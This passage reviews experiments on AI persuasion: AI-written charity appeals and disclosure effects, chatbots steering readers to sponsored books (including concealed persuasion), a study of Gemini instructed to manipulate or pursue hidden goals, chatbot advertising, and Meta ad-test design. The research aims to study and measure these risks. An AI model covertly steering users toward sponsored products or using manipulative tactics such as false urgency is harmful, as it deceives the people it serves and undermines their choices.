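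Likes were only weakly correlated with donations, so a charity that chose its appeals by counting likes would sometimes choose one that raised less money than another would have. Across posts, the correlation between likes and donations was 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.31 in the second. Ratings of persuasiveness were slightly more strongly correlated with donations, at 0.34 and 0.38.

The donations also cannot show whether AI posts increase total giving, because all six posts drew on the same 10 cents. Suppose a reader would have given 5 cents to each of two charities whose posts were both written by people. If one charity switches to an AI post and the reader gives it 6 cents and the other 4, the AI post looks 50% better, but the total is still 10 cents. Every participant saw both kinds of post, so there was no human-only group whose total could serve as a comparison. To check whether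 the fixed budget had created the AI's advantage, Caffier and colleagues analysed how each donor divided what they gave, and the AI's posts still received the larger share (52.7% and 55.3%). This is good evidence that AI posts can draw a larger share of a reader's donations than human posts.

The human writers were not professional fundraisers either. Caffier and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that volunteers and office staff write many charities' posts. That argument is reasonable for small charities but less so for large ones.

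### Moving money to a more effective charity

Some appeals also aim to displace other gifts. Some donors and researchers care more about how much good each dollar does than about how much people give, so they would welcome money moving to a more effective charity. *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion* tested whether a language model could use evidence to persuade people to make that change. In a preregistered experiment, 1,949 Americans divided $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets and which charity evaluators rate highly. They did this before and after either talking with a model that argued for the foundation, reading a fixed message that a model had written, or having a control conversation.

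The conversation raised donations to the foundation by 45.9% relative to the control, and the fixed message raised them by 28.7%. An earlier conference abstract, *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations* (White, Allen and colleagues, 2025), reports nearly the same results, with a rise of 46.6% in a study of 1,952 people.

A 45.9% rise would be about 9 cents of each dollar if the control group gave the foundation 20 cents, and about 18 cents if it gave 40. Participants could not keep any of the dollar, so each extra cent came out of their favourite charity's share. The experiment therefore measures people's willingness to redirect money between charities, which is easier to change than their willingness to give up their own money.

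The fixed message had more than three fifths of the conversation's effect. This may be the more useful finding for a charity, because a message costs almost nothing to send and nobody has to agree to chat. White and colleagues presented the conversation as a test of personalisation, but a conversation also takes longer, can answer objections, and requires the reader to type. Any of these differences could explain the extra effect.

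Whether the redirected money does more good depends on how the two charities compare. A donor who moves 10 cents from an ineffective charity to mosquito nets has probably helped more people, but moving it from an equally effective charity does no additional good. The same question applies to ordinary fundraising experiments, where redirection is harder to see. A participant who gave Save the Children 60p after talking with Claude may have put 60p less in a collection tin that weekend, and Study 4 would have missed this because it recorded donations to only one charity.

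### Telling donors that AI was involved

Caffier and colleagues did not tell their readers who had written each post. *AI helps until you say it does*, by Niu, Wang and colleagues in the *Scandinavian Journal of Economics*, looked at what happens when a charity is open about using AI. Participants received fundraising letters written by either AI or a person, and some of the letters had then been edited by the other. Only some participants learned where their letter came from.

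Without disclosure, AI and human letters raised donations by similar amounts. When readers learned that AI had been involved, the effect disappeared, even if the AI had only edited a letter that a person wrote. Disclosure therefore cost the charity the letter's whole measurable benefit, and not just some extra margin due to AI. (An effect that loses statistical significance has not necessarily fallen to zero, so "disappeared" may overstate the drop.)

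This does not fully agree with research on political messages. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and others saw no label. The arguments moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Inattention is unlikely to explain this, since 92% of those who saw a label believed it.

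The findings may conflict because people judge the two kinds of text differently. Readers can accept an argument for paying college athletes without caring who made it, but a fundraising letter depends on their trusting that the charity means what it writes, and a machine-written plea may seem insincere. Russell James, a professor at Texas Tech University, gives roughly this account in *1 Fundraising finding*, a summary of research by Zhao, Zhou and Chen. He adds that the damage goes away if the charity explains why it used AI, for instance to lower its costs. The findings may also conflict because one study measured money and the other opinions. No experiment has yet varied both the label and the outcome in a way that would separate the two explanations.

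Stated intentions also suggest some resistance to AI appeals. In four studies, *Can AI-Generated Ads With Future Predictions Drive Higher Donations Than Human-Created Ads?* (Song and Song, 2026) found that people generally thought AI-generated donation ads were less credible than human-created ones and were less willing to donate after seeing them. Adding concrete predictions about the future reversed the result, so the resistance probably isn't a fixed dislike of AI.

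Disclosure also matters for the canvasser study, because the participants who talked to Claude did not know it was an AI. If they had known, and had reacted as the readers of Niu and colleagues' letters did, much of the 21.3p could have disappeared. Adding a group who were told at the start that their partner was an AI would have been a simple way to test this. Until someone runs that version, the result applies only when donors don't know the fundraiser is an AI, which is a serious limit for any charity that intends to be honest about using one.

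### Giving from one's own pocket

In most of these experiments, participants had only just received the money and had done little to earn it. People give away such money easily. In Caffier and colleagues' first experiment, 89.8% of participants gave something, and they gave away about 81% of the bonus on average. In the second, 77.3% gave, and the average was 71%. Few charities could expect a response rate near 90% from readers of a social media post.

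The sums are also tiny. AppcoUK's real donors to Save the Children gave about £36.50 each, while the most anyone could give in Study 4 was £1. (At £140 an hour, a ten-minute conversation with a canvasser cost the researchers about £23 and raised 6.6p, so nobody should read the study as an estimate of what fundraising costs.)

The objection that participants were giving away windfall money applies most strongly to the size of an effect. The comparison between groups is still fair, because participants were randomly assigned and all received the same bonus. But a message that persuades people to give an extra 20p of a free pound might persuade them to give much less than an extra fifth of the money in their wallets, or nothing extra. Caffier and colleagues accept that using the researchers' money may have made the decision feel less weighty, and they call for field studies.

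A partial remedy is to make participants earn the money first. Oxley and Searing (2025), in *Emotions vs Efficiency in Fundraising Appeals*, registered an experiment in which people choose between two charity appeals, work at a task for pay, and then decide whether to donate some of their earnings. They planned for 700 participants, half in a university laboratory and half online. The appeals vary in emotional imagery and in what they reveal about the charity's overheads. The experiment doesn't involve AI, but a researcher could easily use the same procedure to test AI appeals.

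Field experiments, in which a charity varies what it sends to its real supporters, remove the problem altogether. They need far more people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two response rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number required in each group is roughly:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If 1% of the people on a mailing list give and a better letter would raise that to 1.2%, a charity needs about 43,000 people per group to detect the difference. In an experiment where participants can donate from a bonus and 77% do, detecting a rise to 83% takes about 700 per group. Researchers with a modest budget can afford only the second test.

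Charities have run large tests of ordinary appeals, and the results have surprised them. *Do Thank-You Calls Increase Charitable Giving?* reports experiments in which public television stations and a national charity chose at random which of 500,000 new donors to call and thank. The calls had no effect, although professional fundraisers had predicted that they would increase the number of donors who gave again by 80%. Henkel, in *Giving from Cues*, describes a field experiment with 105,000 donors in which mentioning fellow donors in an appeal, which was meant to increase giving, reduced it by 33%.

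Online experiments reproduced Henkel's result, which offers some reassurance about cheaper methods. A very specific form of personalisation has also worked in a field test. Munz, Jung and Alter (2020), in *Name similarity encourages generosity*, emailed 30,297 potential donors to DonorsChoose, a site where teachers ask for classroom supplies. People were more likely to open the email, click and donate if the teacher shared their surname, and they gave more money overall. But a shared surname is an accurate and striking coincidence, so this result may be weak evidence about the effect of posts that a model has tailored to a reader's age and politics.

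No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned AI-written and human-written appeals to donors giving their own money. Instead, there are some encouraging stories. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025) describes an AI avatar that more than a dozen American colleges and universities tried out on their donors by text, email and video. Donors knew that it was an AI, and some gave, which suggests that disclosure doesn't put everyone off. But the account comes from the fundraisers who used the avatar and the founder of the company that made it, and measuring the avatar's effect on giving would require a randomly chosen control group.

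The same problem affects The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Barking Up the Right Tree* (2024), about an animal shelter in southwest Florida. The shelter used AI to write a summer campaign in the voices of a dog and a cat named Max and Whiskers, and donations rose. The shelter did not usually run a summer campaign, so a letter from the director might have had the same effect.

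## Purchases and other choices made in conversation with an AI

Unlike donors, buyers get something in return for their money, and it may be worth less than they paid. Experiments on purchases can therefore measure whether persuasion left people worse off, as well as whether it worked. Two large studies from 2026 tested chatbots on choices of this kind. Both ran online with paid participants, so their value as evidence depends on how much the participants had at stake.

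### What makes a laboratory choice consequential

People tend to choose more carefully when they have something to lose. Participants lose nothing by carelessly answering a question such as "Which of these would you buy?", so a researcher should let them spend money they could otherwise keep. Participants should also receive what they choose, because someone who doubts a product will arrive has little reason to think about whether they want it.

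A bad choice should also leave the participant worse off. If a chatbot talks someone into buying one of two equally good phone chargers at the same price, the purchase is real but the buyer has lost nothing. To measure harm, the researcher needs an option that is verifiably worse, such as the same charger at twice the price. The quiz in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment met this condition, because participants who accepted a wrong answer reduced their chances of a bonus.

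Participants who expect to receive a product will choose carefully even if it never arrives, so a convincing pretence can still produce valid data. But this deceives them, and people who take part in many studies may stop believing what researchers promise.

### A chatbot that promotes books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book to receive after the study. The catalogue had 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Software randomly selected a fifth of the books shown to each person and treated them as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the rest, and someone who ignored the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

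One group used an ordinary search page. The other four groups talked with one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b), and the researchers found no significant differences between the models.

| Condition | How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book over $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | Put them at the top of the results, unlabelled | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% |
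| Chat, placement only | Showed them first but described every book neutrally | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% |
| Chat, persuasion | Tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% |
| Chat, persuasion with disclosure | Did the same, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | Tried to persuade people without letting them notice | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% |

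Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not significantly change how often people chose sponsored books, but telling the chatbot to persuade them raised sponsored choices by 34.4 points. The persuading models wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on its rivals, and they often attached warnings or caveats to the rivals. They rarely gave outright false praise. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model cast more doubt on the others, but this association may not be causal because the models chose their own tactics.

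Disclosure reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the labels may have had no effect or may have prevented as many as a quarter of the sponsored choices. Salvi and colleagues also ran the disclosure and concealment conditions two weeks after the other three, so differences between the two groups of recruits could have affected this comparison.

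Most participants did not notice the persuasion, and even with a warning and labels, only 39.9% reported any bias or promotional steering. The researchers suggest that people saw the labels but did not connect them to the chatbot's arguments. Concealment reduced awareness to about the level in the placement conditions, but it also made the chatbot less persuasive.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or swap it for $1, and about two thirds took the dollar. In a pilot that offered $2 instead, almost everyone took the money. Although the books were priced at around $7, most participants valued theirs at about $1 or less, so they had little to lose by picking the wrong one.

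If people were equally likely to keep sponsored and unsponsored books, about 23 in 100 people in the persuasion condition kept a sponsored book, compared with 7 in the search condition. The 23% is closer to a sales figure than the 61.2%, and the relative gap between the conditions is just as wide.

Salvi and colleagues argue that the models genuinely convinced people, because persuaded participants who were offered a swap kept their books about as often as everyone else. But people made this decision soon after the sales pitch and before reading the book, so keeping it shows only that the book still appealed to them. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion condition and by 1.2 points in the search condition. In the undisclosed persuasion condition, this was a net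 loss of about one in seven of those who had kept their book.

Because of logistical problems, no one received a book, and the researchers instead paid the book's retail price in cash to those who had kept their choice. They learned of the problem only after collecting the data, so it cannot have influenced anyone's choice. The experiment therefore does well on expected delivery but poorly on the other two criteria, since participants risked at most a dollar and the sponsored books were as good as the others. It is strong evidence that a chatbot can redirect a choice people care little about, but much weaker evidence about choosing a laptop or a pension. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one type of product in one session.

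### Google DeepMind's test of harmful manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country. They define manipulation as persuasion that undermines a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

In each study, one group talked with a model that had instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another group's model had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent information. The control group read cards that also favoured one side. The researchers reported their results as odds ratios, but their published counts give these percentages:

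| Subject | Action | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Sign a petition | 33.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% |
| Public policy | Donate from a bonus | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |
| Finance | Ask to consult a financial adviser | 17.0% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| Finance | Invest a bonus | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| Health | Ask to consult a health adviser | 20.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% |
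| Health | Give up bonus money for a supplement | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |

Only two of the six actions, petition signing and investing, rose significantly. An odds ratio can make such effects look larger than they are, because it compares the odds of acting (the number of people who act divided by the number who don't). With the manipulative model, the odds ratio for investing was 1.52, but only about 20% more people invested.

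The investment result is also hard to interpret as harm. The model argued for one of two funds, one safe and one risky, and participants then decided whether to stake an extra bonus on their chosen mix. In Britain, a £1 stake could grow to £2, stay the same or shrink to 50p, so investing would make money on average if a gain was more than half as likely as a loss. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking with a model may have helped people engage with the details, so some of the extra investors may have made a better decision.

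The model also changed which fund people preferred. Among participants who started out favouring the other fund, 65% switched after talking with the manipulative model, compared with 35% after reading the cards. This 30-point gap is three times the rise in investing.

The petition result has a different problem. Participants saw a petition that matched their final view, and the researchers counted signatures only for the side that the model or cards had favoured. A chatbot that persuaded more people would collect more signatures even if it made nobody more willing to act. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this by showing the same petition to everyone assigned to a topic, whatever they believed by then.

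Participants thought that real money was at stake, up to $3 for donations in the United States. But the researchers had invented the charities, the funds and the supplements, and they stopped participants from leaving the browser window to look them up. They explained the deception afterwards with a video and a compulsory quiz. Akbulut and colleagues argue that an experiment should not cause real harm, which is a good reason for the pretence. The pretence also meant that nobody faced an option known to be bad, since each supplement, for instance, had its own advantages and drawbacks. The study shows whether people acted after hearing one side, but not whether the model could get them to act against their own interests.

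The researchers also warn that results from one country may not apply in another, because outcomes in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States. However, their tests combined all the conditions, so they show only that Indian participants signed, gave or changed their minds at different rates overall. To find out whether the model affected Indian participants differently, the researchers would need to compare the gap between the AI and control groups across countries.

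### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) from how far people's beliefs or behaviour change (efficacy). To measure propensity, they had another language model check every reply in the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. The model told to manipulate used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies, and the model given only a hidden goal did so in 8.8%.

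The manipulative model gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other version, but people's behaviour differed little. Petition signing was 1.5 points higher with the manipulative model, with a 95% interval from 2.4 points lower to 5.5 higher, and donations were almost identical. In finance and health, the manipulative model strengthened existing preferences in more people than the other version did, but the researchers did not measure how often the models gave manipulative replies in those areas.

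Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while casting other groups as enemies was associated with more. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did. The associations with belief change are weak evidence, partly because a model may use guilt when someone is already resisting. The automated judge was also unreliable on difficult cases, where it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time.

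Comparing the two versions is more informative because the researchers randomly assigned people to them. The hidden-goal version would look much safer on a test that only counted manipulative replies, although it got nearly as many people to sign. Counting only signatures would miss the manipulation, which Akbulut and colleagues consider harmful even when it fails.

### Advertising inside chatbots

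OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. It has since expanded them to 89 countries and claims to have more than 100,000 advertisers. The advertisements appear as sponsored cards separate from the answer, and OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that they do not change what ChatGPT writes. If so, ChatGPT's advertising is closer to the placement conditions in the book experiment than to the condition that reached 61.2%.

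Companies have published a few results, but none shows how much advertisements in a chatbot change what people buy. OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* mentions an unnamed online retailer whose sales came to three times its advertising spend over 28 days. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) reports a 20-day experiment in Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, where a new system for selecting advertisements raised a standard measure of revenue by 22% and the frequency of advertisements by 74%. The Copilot figures measure what the platform earned and how many advertisements it showed, but not whether anyone bought something they would not have bought otherwise.

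Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ad CTR Topped 1% In 4 Markets, Not In The U.S* reports click-through rates for ChatGPT advertisements from a panel of users run by Similarweb, which sells a tool for tracking those advertisements. The rate was 0.73% in the United States and 1.91% in Brazil. Similarweb divided clicks by the number of replies that contained an advertisement. It did not release the underlying counts, so readers cannot tell how precise the rates are.

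The most detailed evidence on purchases comes from a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, summarised in Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S*. Kaiser advises the company that supplied the data. Across 102 advertisers' websites, 0.37% of American visits from ChatGPT advertisements ended in a purchase, compared with 1.17% of visits from paid search.

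Results varied widely around that average. Of the 87 advertisers who bought both kinds of advertising, 73 made no sales from 18,726 ChatGPT visits. At the average rate, those visits would have produced about 70 sales. One advertiser accounted for two thirds of ChatGPT purchases across the 102 sites. The comparison also can't establish cause, because advertisers chose where to advertise and people who search for a product may already be closer to buying it.

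Even the basic counts may be wrong. Digiday's *OpenAI's measurement gaps are keeping ChatGPT ads budgets at test level* describes an agency whose own tracking found 20 clicks when ChatGPT reported about 100. In another of the agency's campaigns, ChatGPT still showed no conversions two weeks after customers had filled in forms. In Journal du Net's *ChatGPT Ads*, a French agency says that, for some accounts, ChatGPT reported twice as many conversions as seemed to have taken place.

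To be evidence of persuasion, a company's results would need to include a comparison with a randomly chosen group of eligible users who did not see the advertisement, as in a lift test. Without that comparison, a loss can look like a threefold return. Suppose a retailer spends $10,000 and the platform credits its advertisements with $30,000 of sales. If 80% of those sales would have happened anyway, the advertisements brought in only $6,000, less than they cost. The company would also need to publish the number of people in each group, purchases net of refunds over a period fixed in advance, and results for all the advertisers tested, not just one success. Ideally, someone other than the seller of the advertising would check the counts.

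Kaiser and Schulze suggest that clicks on ChatGPT advertisements may be worth little because the advertisements are separate from the answers. Moving them into the answers could make each click more valuable, but people might trust ChatGPT less. The book experiment supports both predictions, since persuasion in the conversation more than doubled sponsored choices and some participants gave up their books once they learned of the persuasion. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI is exploring "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT, so its advertisements may not stay separate from its answers.

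## How advertising tests isolate the effect of a message

Companies that sell online advertising space also let advertisers run experiments. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offers two main kinds. A lift test measures the effect of advertising by comparing people who can see an advertisement with a randomly chosen group who can't. An A/B test compares versions of an advertisement with each other and has no group without advertising. Both reach people who are scrolling through a feed, not answering a survey for pay. But the platform's software decides who sees each advertisement, which can distort the result of an A/B test.

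### How a lift test works

Whenever a Facebook user is due to see an advertisement, Meta holds an instant auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The winner depends on each advertiser's bid and on relevance, which is mainly the software's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants.

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta runs experiments within its advertising auction. The software randomly assigns each user to a test or control group and runs the auction the same way for both. When the advertisement wins an auction for someone in the control group, the software removes it just before display and shows the runner-up instead, so people in that group see what they would have seen without the campaign.

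Meta then compares purchases, or another outcome such as app installations, across everyone in the two groups, including people in the test group who never saw the advertisement. Leaving those people out would bias the comparison, because the software does not choose at random who sees the advertisement. But including them makes the effect harder to detect. If only half the test group sees the advertisement, the average effect across the group is half as large as it would be if everyone saw it, and the advertiser needs about four times as many people to detect it.

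Some earlier tests showed the control group an unrelated public service announcement. Braun and Schwartz (2024) explain in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* that this fails because the software targets the announcement, like any advertisement, at the people most likely to respond to it. The two groups then contain different kinds of people.

### What an A/B test leaves out

In an A/B test, the software assigns each user at random to one version. Someone assigned to version A can never see version B, but they may not see version A either, because that version still has to win an auction to be shown. Meta counts only the purchases it can link to the advertisement and picks the version with the lowest cost per purchase as the winner.

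The less effective version of an ad can win a test that counts people who would have bought anyway. Suppose Meta credits version A with 30 purchases and version B with 20, at the same total cost. If 25 of A's buyers and 5 of B's would have bought regardless, A wins the test even though it caused only 5 purchases and B caused 15.

### Divergent delivery

An A/B test can also make the less effective version look better because the software shows the two versions to different kinds of people. Researchers call this divergent delivery.

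Suppose a wildlife charity tests two versions of an appeal. Version A has a picture of a puffin and version B a picture of a family on a beach. Half the audience are birdwatchers. Whichever version they see, birdwatchers click 2% of the time and everyone else clicks 1% of the time.

1. The software splits the audience at random, so half the people eligible for each version are birdwatchers.
2. It predicts that birdwatchers will like the puffin, and sends 80% of version A's impressions to them and 20% to everyone else. It has no such prediction for version B, whose impressions split 50/50.
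3. Version A's click-through rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 1% = 1.8%.
4. Version B's click-through rate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 1% = 1.5%.

The charity sees a 20% higher click rate for version A than for version B, although the two are equally persuasive. Version A could win even if version B were more persuasive. If version B raised the click rate of both groups by 0.1 percentage points, to 2.1% and 1.1%, its overall rate would be 1.6%, still lower than version A's. A larger test would only make the charity more confident in the wrong answer.

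Braun and Schwartz point out that running a lift test on each version doesn't solve this either. Each test correctly measures its version's effect on the people who were due to see it, but those people still differ between versions. If birdwatchers respond more strongly than others to any appeal about wildlife, version A will show the larger lift.

Braun and Schwartz observed divergent delivery in 2018 while testing job advertisements for the City of Detroit. They targeted all 14 advertisements at everyone aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of City Hall on the American side of the border. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw advertisements for domestic violence officers, which pictured mostly women, and 47.4% of those who saw advertisements for patrol officers, which had a man in the foreground. The share of women differed more between two public service announcements, at 57.0% and 50.8%.

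These gaps are small, and if gender were the only difference, the researchers could have corrected for it by reweighting the results. But gender is one of the few characteristics the platform reports. The software also uses browsing, likes and past clicks, which advertisers never see.

### How common the problem is

Burtch and colleagues could use data that outsiders can't see, because four of the five researchers work for Meta, one of them part-time. They compared groups on 14 ordinary characteristics, such as age, gender and number of friends, and on the 72 numbers that Meta's software uses to summarise each user when it targets advertising.

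In 3,204 lift tests, 5% of the differences between groups were statistically significant, which is what chance alone would produce, compared with 25% in 181,890 A/B tests. Even trivial differences can be statistically significant in very large tests, so the researchers also counted how many differences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a difference that matters.

| Tests | Number of tests | Differences above 0.2 standard deviations |
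|---|---|---|
| Lift tests | 3,204 | 0.16% |
| All A/B tests | 181,890 | 22% |
| A/B tests with matched settings, aiming for traffic | 16,035 | 29% |
| A/B tests with matched settings, aiming for conversions | 8,173 | 14% |
| A/B tests with matched settings, aiming for awareness | 612 | 5% |
| Awareness tests that also used one still image per version and about one impression per person | 3 | 0% |

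"Matched settings" means that both versions had the same goal, target audience, budget and bid. Matching these did not prevent imbalance, and its size also depended heavily on which goal the advertiser chose. When the goal is awareness, the software tries to reach as many people as possible, while for other goals it looks for people likely to act. Tests that aimed for traffic, the natural choice for someone who wants to count clicks on Meta, had the worst imbalance in the table.

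Burtch and colleagues recommend the following settings for anyone who wants to isolate the effect of the content:

- **Goal.** Ask for reach, not clicks or purchases.
- **Delivery.** Give every version the same audience, budget, bid strategy and schedule.
- **Placement.** Choose by hand where the advertisements appear. If Meta chooses, one version may run mostly on Instagram and another mostly on Facebook.
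- **Frequency.** Limit each person to about one impression.

They also suggest a check that outsiders can make, since advertisers can see the age and gender of the people who saw each version. If the difference between the groups on either has a *t*-statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) above 1.5, the groups probably also differ in ways advertisers can't see.

The evidence that these settings work is thin. Only three of the 181,890 tests met the strictest criteria. The researchers then found 17 older tests that met them, and 2.8% of the differences in those tests exceeded the threshold. They also found a five-version test that one of them had run, in which no differences exceeded it. For all 18 of these additional tests, they had only a 1% sample of impressions, which makes imbalance harder to detect with a significance test. They accept that no combination of settings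 guarantees balance.

### Two different questions

Braun and Schwartz object that Meta describes its A/B tests with words such as "experiment" and "randomized", so advertisers reasonably assume they are learning about the ads' content. They add that platforms have little incentive to show every version to the same mix of people, because doing so would reduce clicks and revenue.

Burtch and colleagues reply that divergent delivery is intentional and useful. An advertiser usually wants to know which version to run next month on the same platform, where the same software will choose the audience. The wildlife charity can then use 1.8% and 1.5% as its forecasts, and it should run the puffin ad.

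Braun and Schwartz (2025) largely agree. In *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?*, a summary for marketers, they advise advertisers with that goal to keep using A/B tests. They object to applying the result elsewhere, as when a charity puts the puffin on posters or a researcher concludes that animals are more persuasive than families. In *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint about how marketing researchers describe these studies.

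Researchers still disagree about whether an advertiser can isolate the effect of an ad's content. Braun and Schwartz argue that nobody can switch off targeting by relevance, and that balance on age and gender doesn't prove balance on everything else. Burtch and colleagues' few well-configured tests suggest that careful settings can make the hidden differences between audiences small, but outside researchers can't check this for their own tests. Studies of whether AI writes more persuasive text than people need to isolate the effect of the text.

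### A careful test of comment sections

Donati and Song (2026) took more precautions than most in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, which tested how the comments under a Facebook post affect other people who see it. Working with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, they showed about a million users the same post as an advert, with either no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. All the comments came from real users who had seen the post in an earlier campaign.

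They gave each version the same budget, launched all the versions together, and asked Meta to optimise for reach instead of engagement. They also bought enough advertising to show the post to nearly everyone in their chosen areas, and by their most cautious estimate reached over 95% of the available audience. This is a strong defence against divergent delivery, because software that has to reach everybody can't select who sees the post.

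The researchers aimed for one impression per person and averaged 1.12. Age, gender and the cost of reaching people were almost identical across versions. The researchers also hid new comments as they arrived, so that people in the same group kept seeing the same thing. This means the experiment can't show what happens when a hostile comment starts an argument.

Opposing comments raised the share of people who clicked the link by 0.034 percentage points, or about 15%. Comments, reactions and shares rose by about 43%.

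Researchers can't always control delivery this well. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) tested advertisements on X in 400 separate areas, with five versions competing in each. Automated bidding could divide spending unevenly among the versions, so they adjusted their results for the amount spent. This adjustment is less reliable than setting equal budgets in advance, since the software may spend more on a version because people are responding to it.

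### How many impressions a test needs

Clicks are rare, so even a well-designed test needs a lot of impressions. When two rates are close together, the formula given earlier for fundraising letters, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference, simplifies to:

*n* ≈ 15.7 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *n* is the number of impressions for each version, *p* is the average of the two rates, and *d* is the difference between them.

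Suppose one version gets clicks on 0.65% of impressions and another on 0.76%. The average is 0.705% and the difference is 0.11 points, so:

*n* ≈ 15.7 × 0.00705 × 0.99295 / 0.0011² ≈ 91,000

Suppose that 2% of the people who click go on to buy, whichever version they saw. The purchase rates are then 0.0130% and 0.0152% of impressions. The relative gap is the same as for clicks, but the test needs about 4.6 million impressions per version, or 50 times as many. The number of events (clicks or purchases) matters more than the number of impressions, and both tests compare roughly 600 events with 700.

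Donati and Song paid about $9.60 per thousand impressions. At that price, the click test would cost about $1,700 for both versions together, and the purchase test about $88,000.

The formula assumes that impressions are independent, as if each one went to a new person. In practice the same person may see an advertisement five times and ignore it every time, which provides less information than five people ignoring it once. A standard correction multiplies the required number by:

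1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of impressions per person and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's responses. With five impressions each and a correlation of 0.1, the click test would need about 127,000 impressions per version instead of 91,000. Burtch and colleagues explain that Meta's own A/B calculations also treat each impression as a separate chance of a conversion. Meta is therefore probably overconfident about its winners when people see an advertisement repeatedly.

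### Why clicks are a poor proxy for purchases

Counting clicks is far cheaper than counting purchases, but clicks are a good substitute only if the version that gets more clicks also gets more purchases. Suppose the version with the 0.76% click rate attracts more idle people, so that only 1.5% of its visitors buy instead of 2%. Then 0.0114% of its impressions would lead to a purchase, compared with 0.0130% for the other version, which got fewer clicks.

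Some clicks are accidents, especially on phones. *Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising* (2023) describes a change to Verizon Media's click-prediction software that filtered out accidental clicks. In an 11-day test, revenue per impression rose by 1.18%. Accidental clicks were evidently common enough to skew the old software's predictions, although we can't tell from the revenue gain how common they were.

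Other people click because something looks unusual. *Contextual Visual Distinctiveness in Online Product Search* (2026) found that when a product stood out visually in a list of search results, clicks on it were about 7% less likely to lead to a purchase or an addition to the basket. Curiosity would explain this, but the product may also have been easier to find, and so attracted extra shoppers who were less keen to buy. In that case, its total sales could still have risen.

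People also buy without clicking. NZ Herald describes a study in which online advertisements increased a retailer's sales by 5%. 93% of the sales took place in shops, and people who had never clicked accounted for 78% of the increase, so counting clicks would have missed most of the advertising's effect.

Several studies have tested how well clicks predict sales, and the most negative result comes from *Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising*, a 2012 working paper by Dalessandro, Hook and colleagues. They showed banner advertisements to randomly chosen web users in 58 campaigns, then trained models to predict who would click, visit the brand's website or buy. Models trained on clicks were no better than random guessing at finding buyers. Models trained on website visits did well, often better than models trained on purchases, because purchases were so scarce. Almost half the campaigns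 produced fewer than one purchase per million impressions. The result may understate how well clicks predict purchases today, because most of the researchers worked for a company that sold advertising services, and banner advertisements of that era often relied on flashy tricks to attract clicks.

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. The researchers ran experiments on the live campaigns of more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's software targeted likely buyers as usual for most of each campaign's traffic, and likely clickers for a small share. The researchers withheld the advertisements from some users in both cases, so they could count the extra customers that each approach produced.

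With the usual approach, the median cost of an extra customer was $38.16. Looking for clickers raised it by 31%, to $49.93, and about 90% of campaigns did worse. Put another way, $1,000 bought about 26 extra customers when the software looked for buyers and about 20 when it looked for clickers. Clicks were therefore an inferior guide but far from a useless one. (Two of the four researchers worked for Meta, which benefits if advertisers value the purchase data it collects from other websites.)

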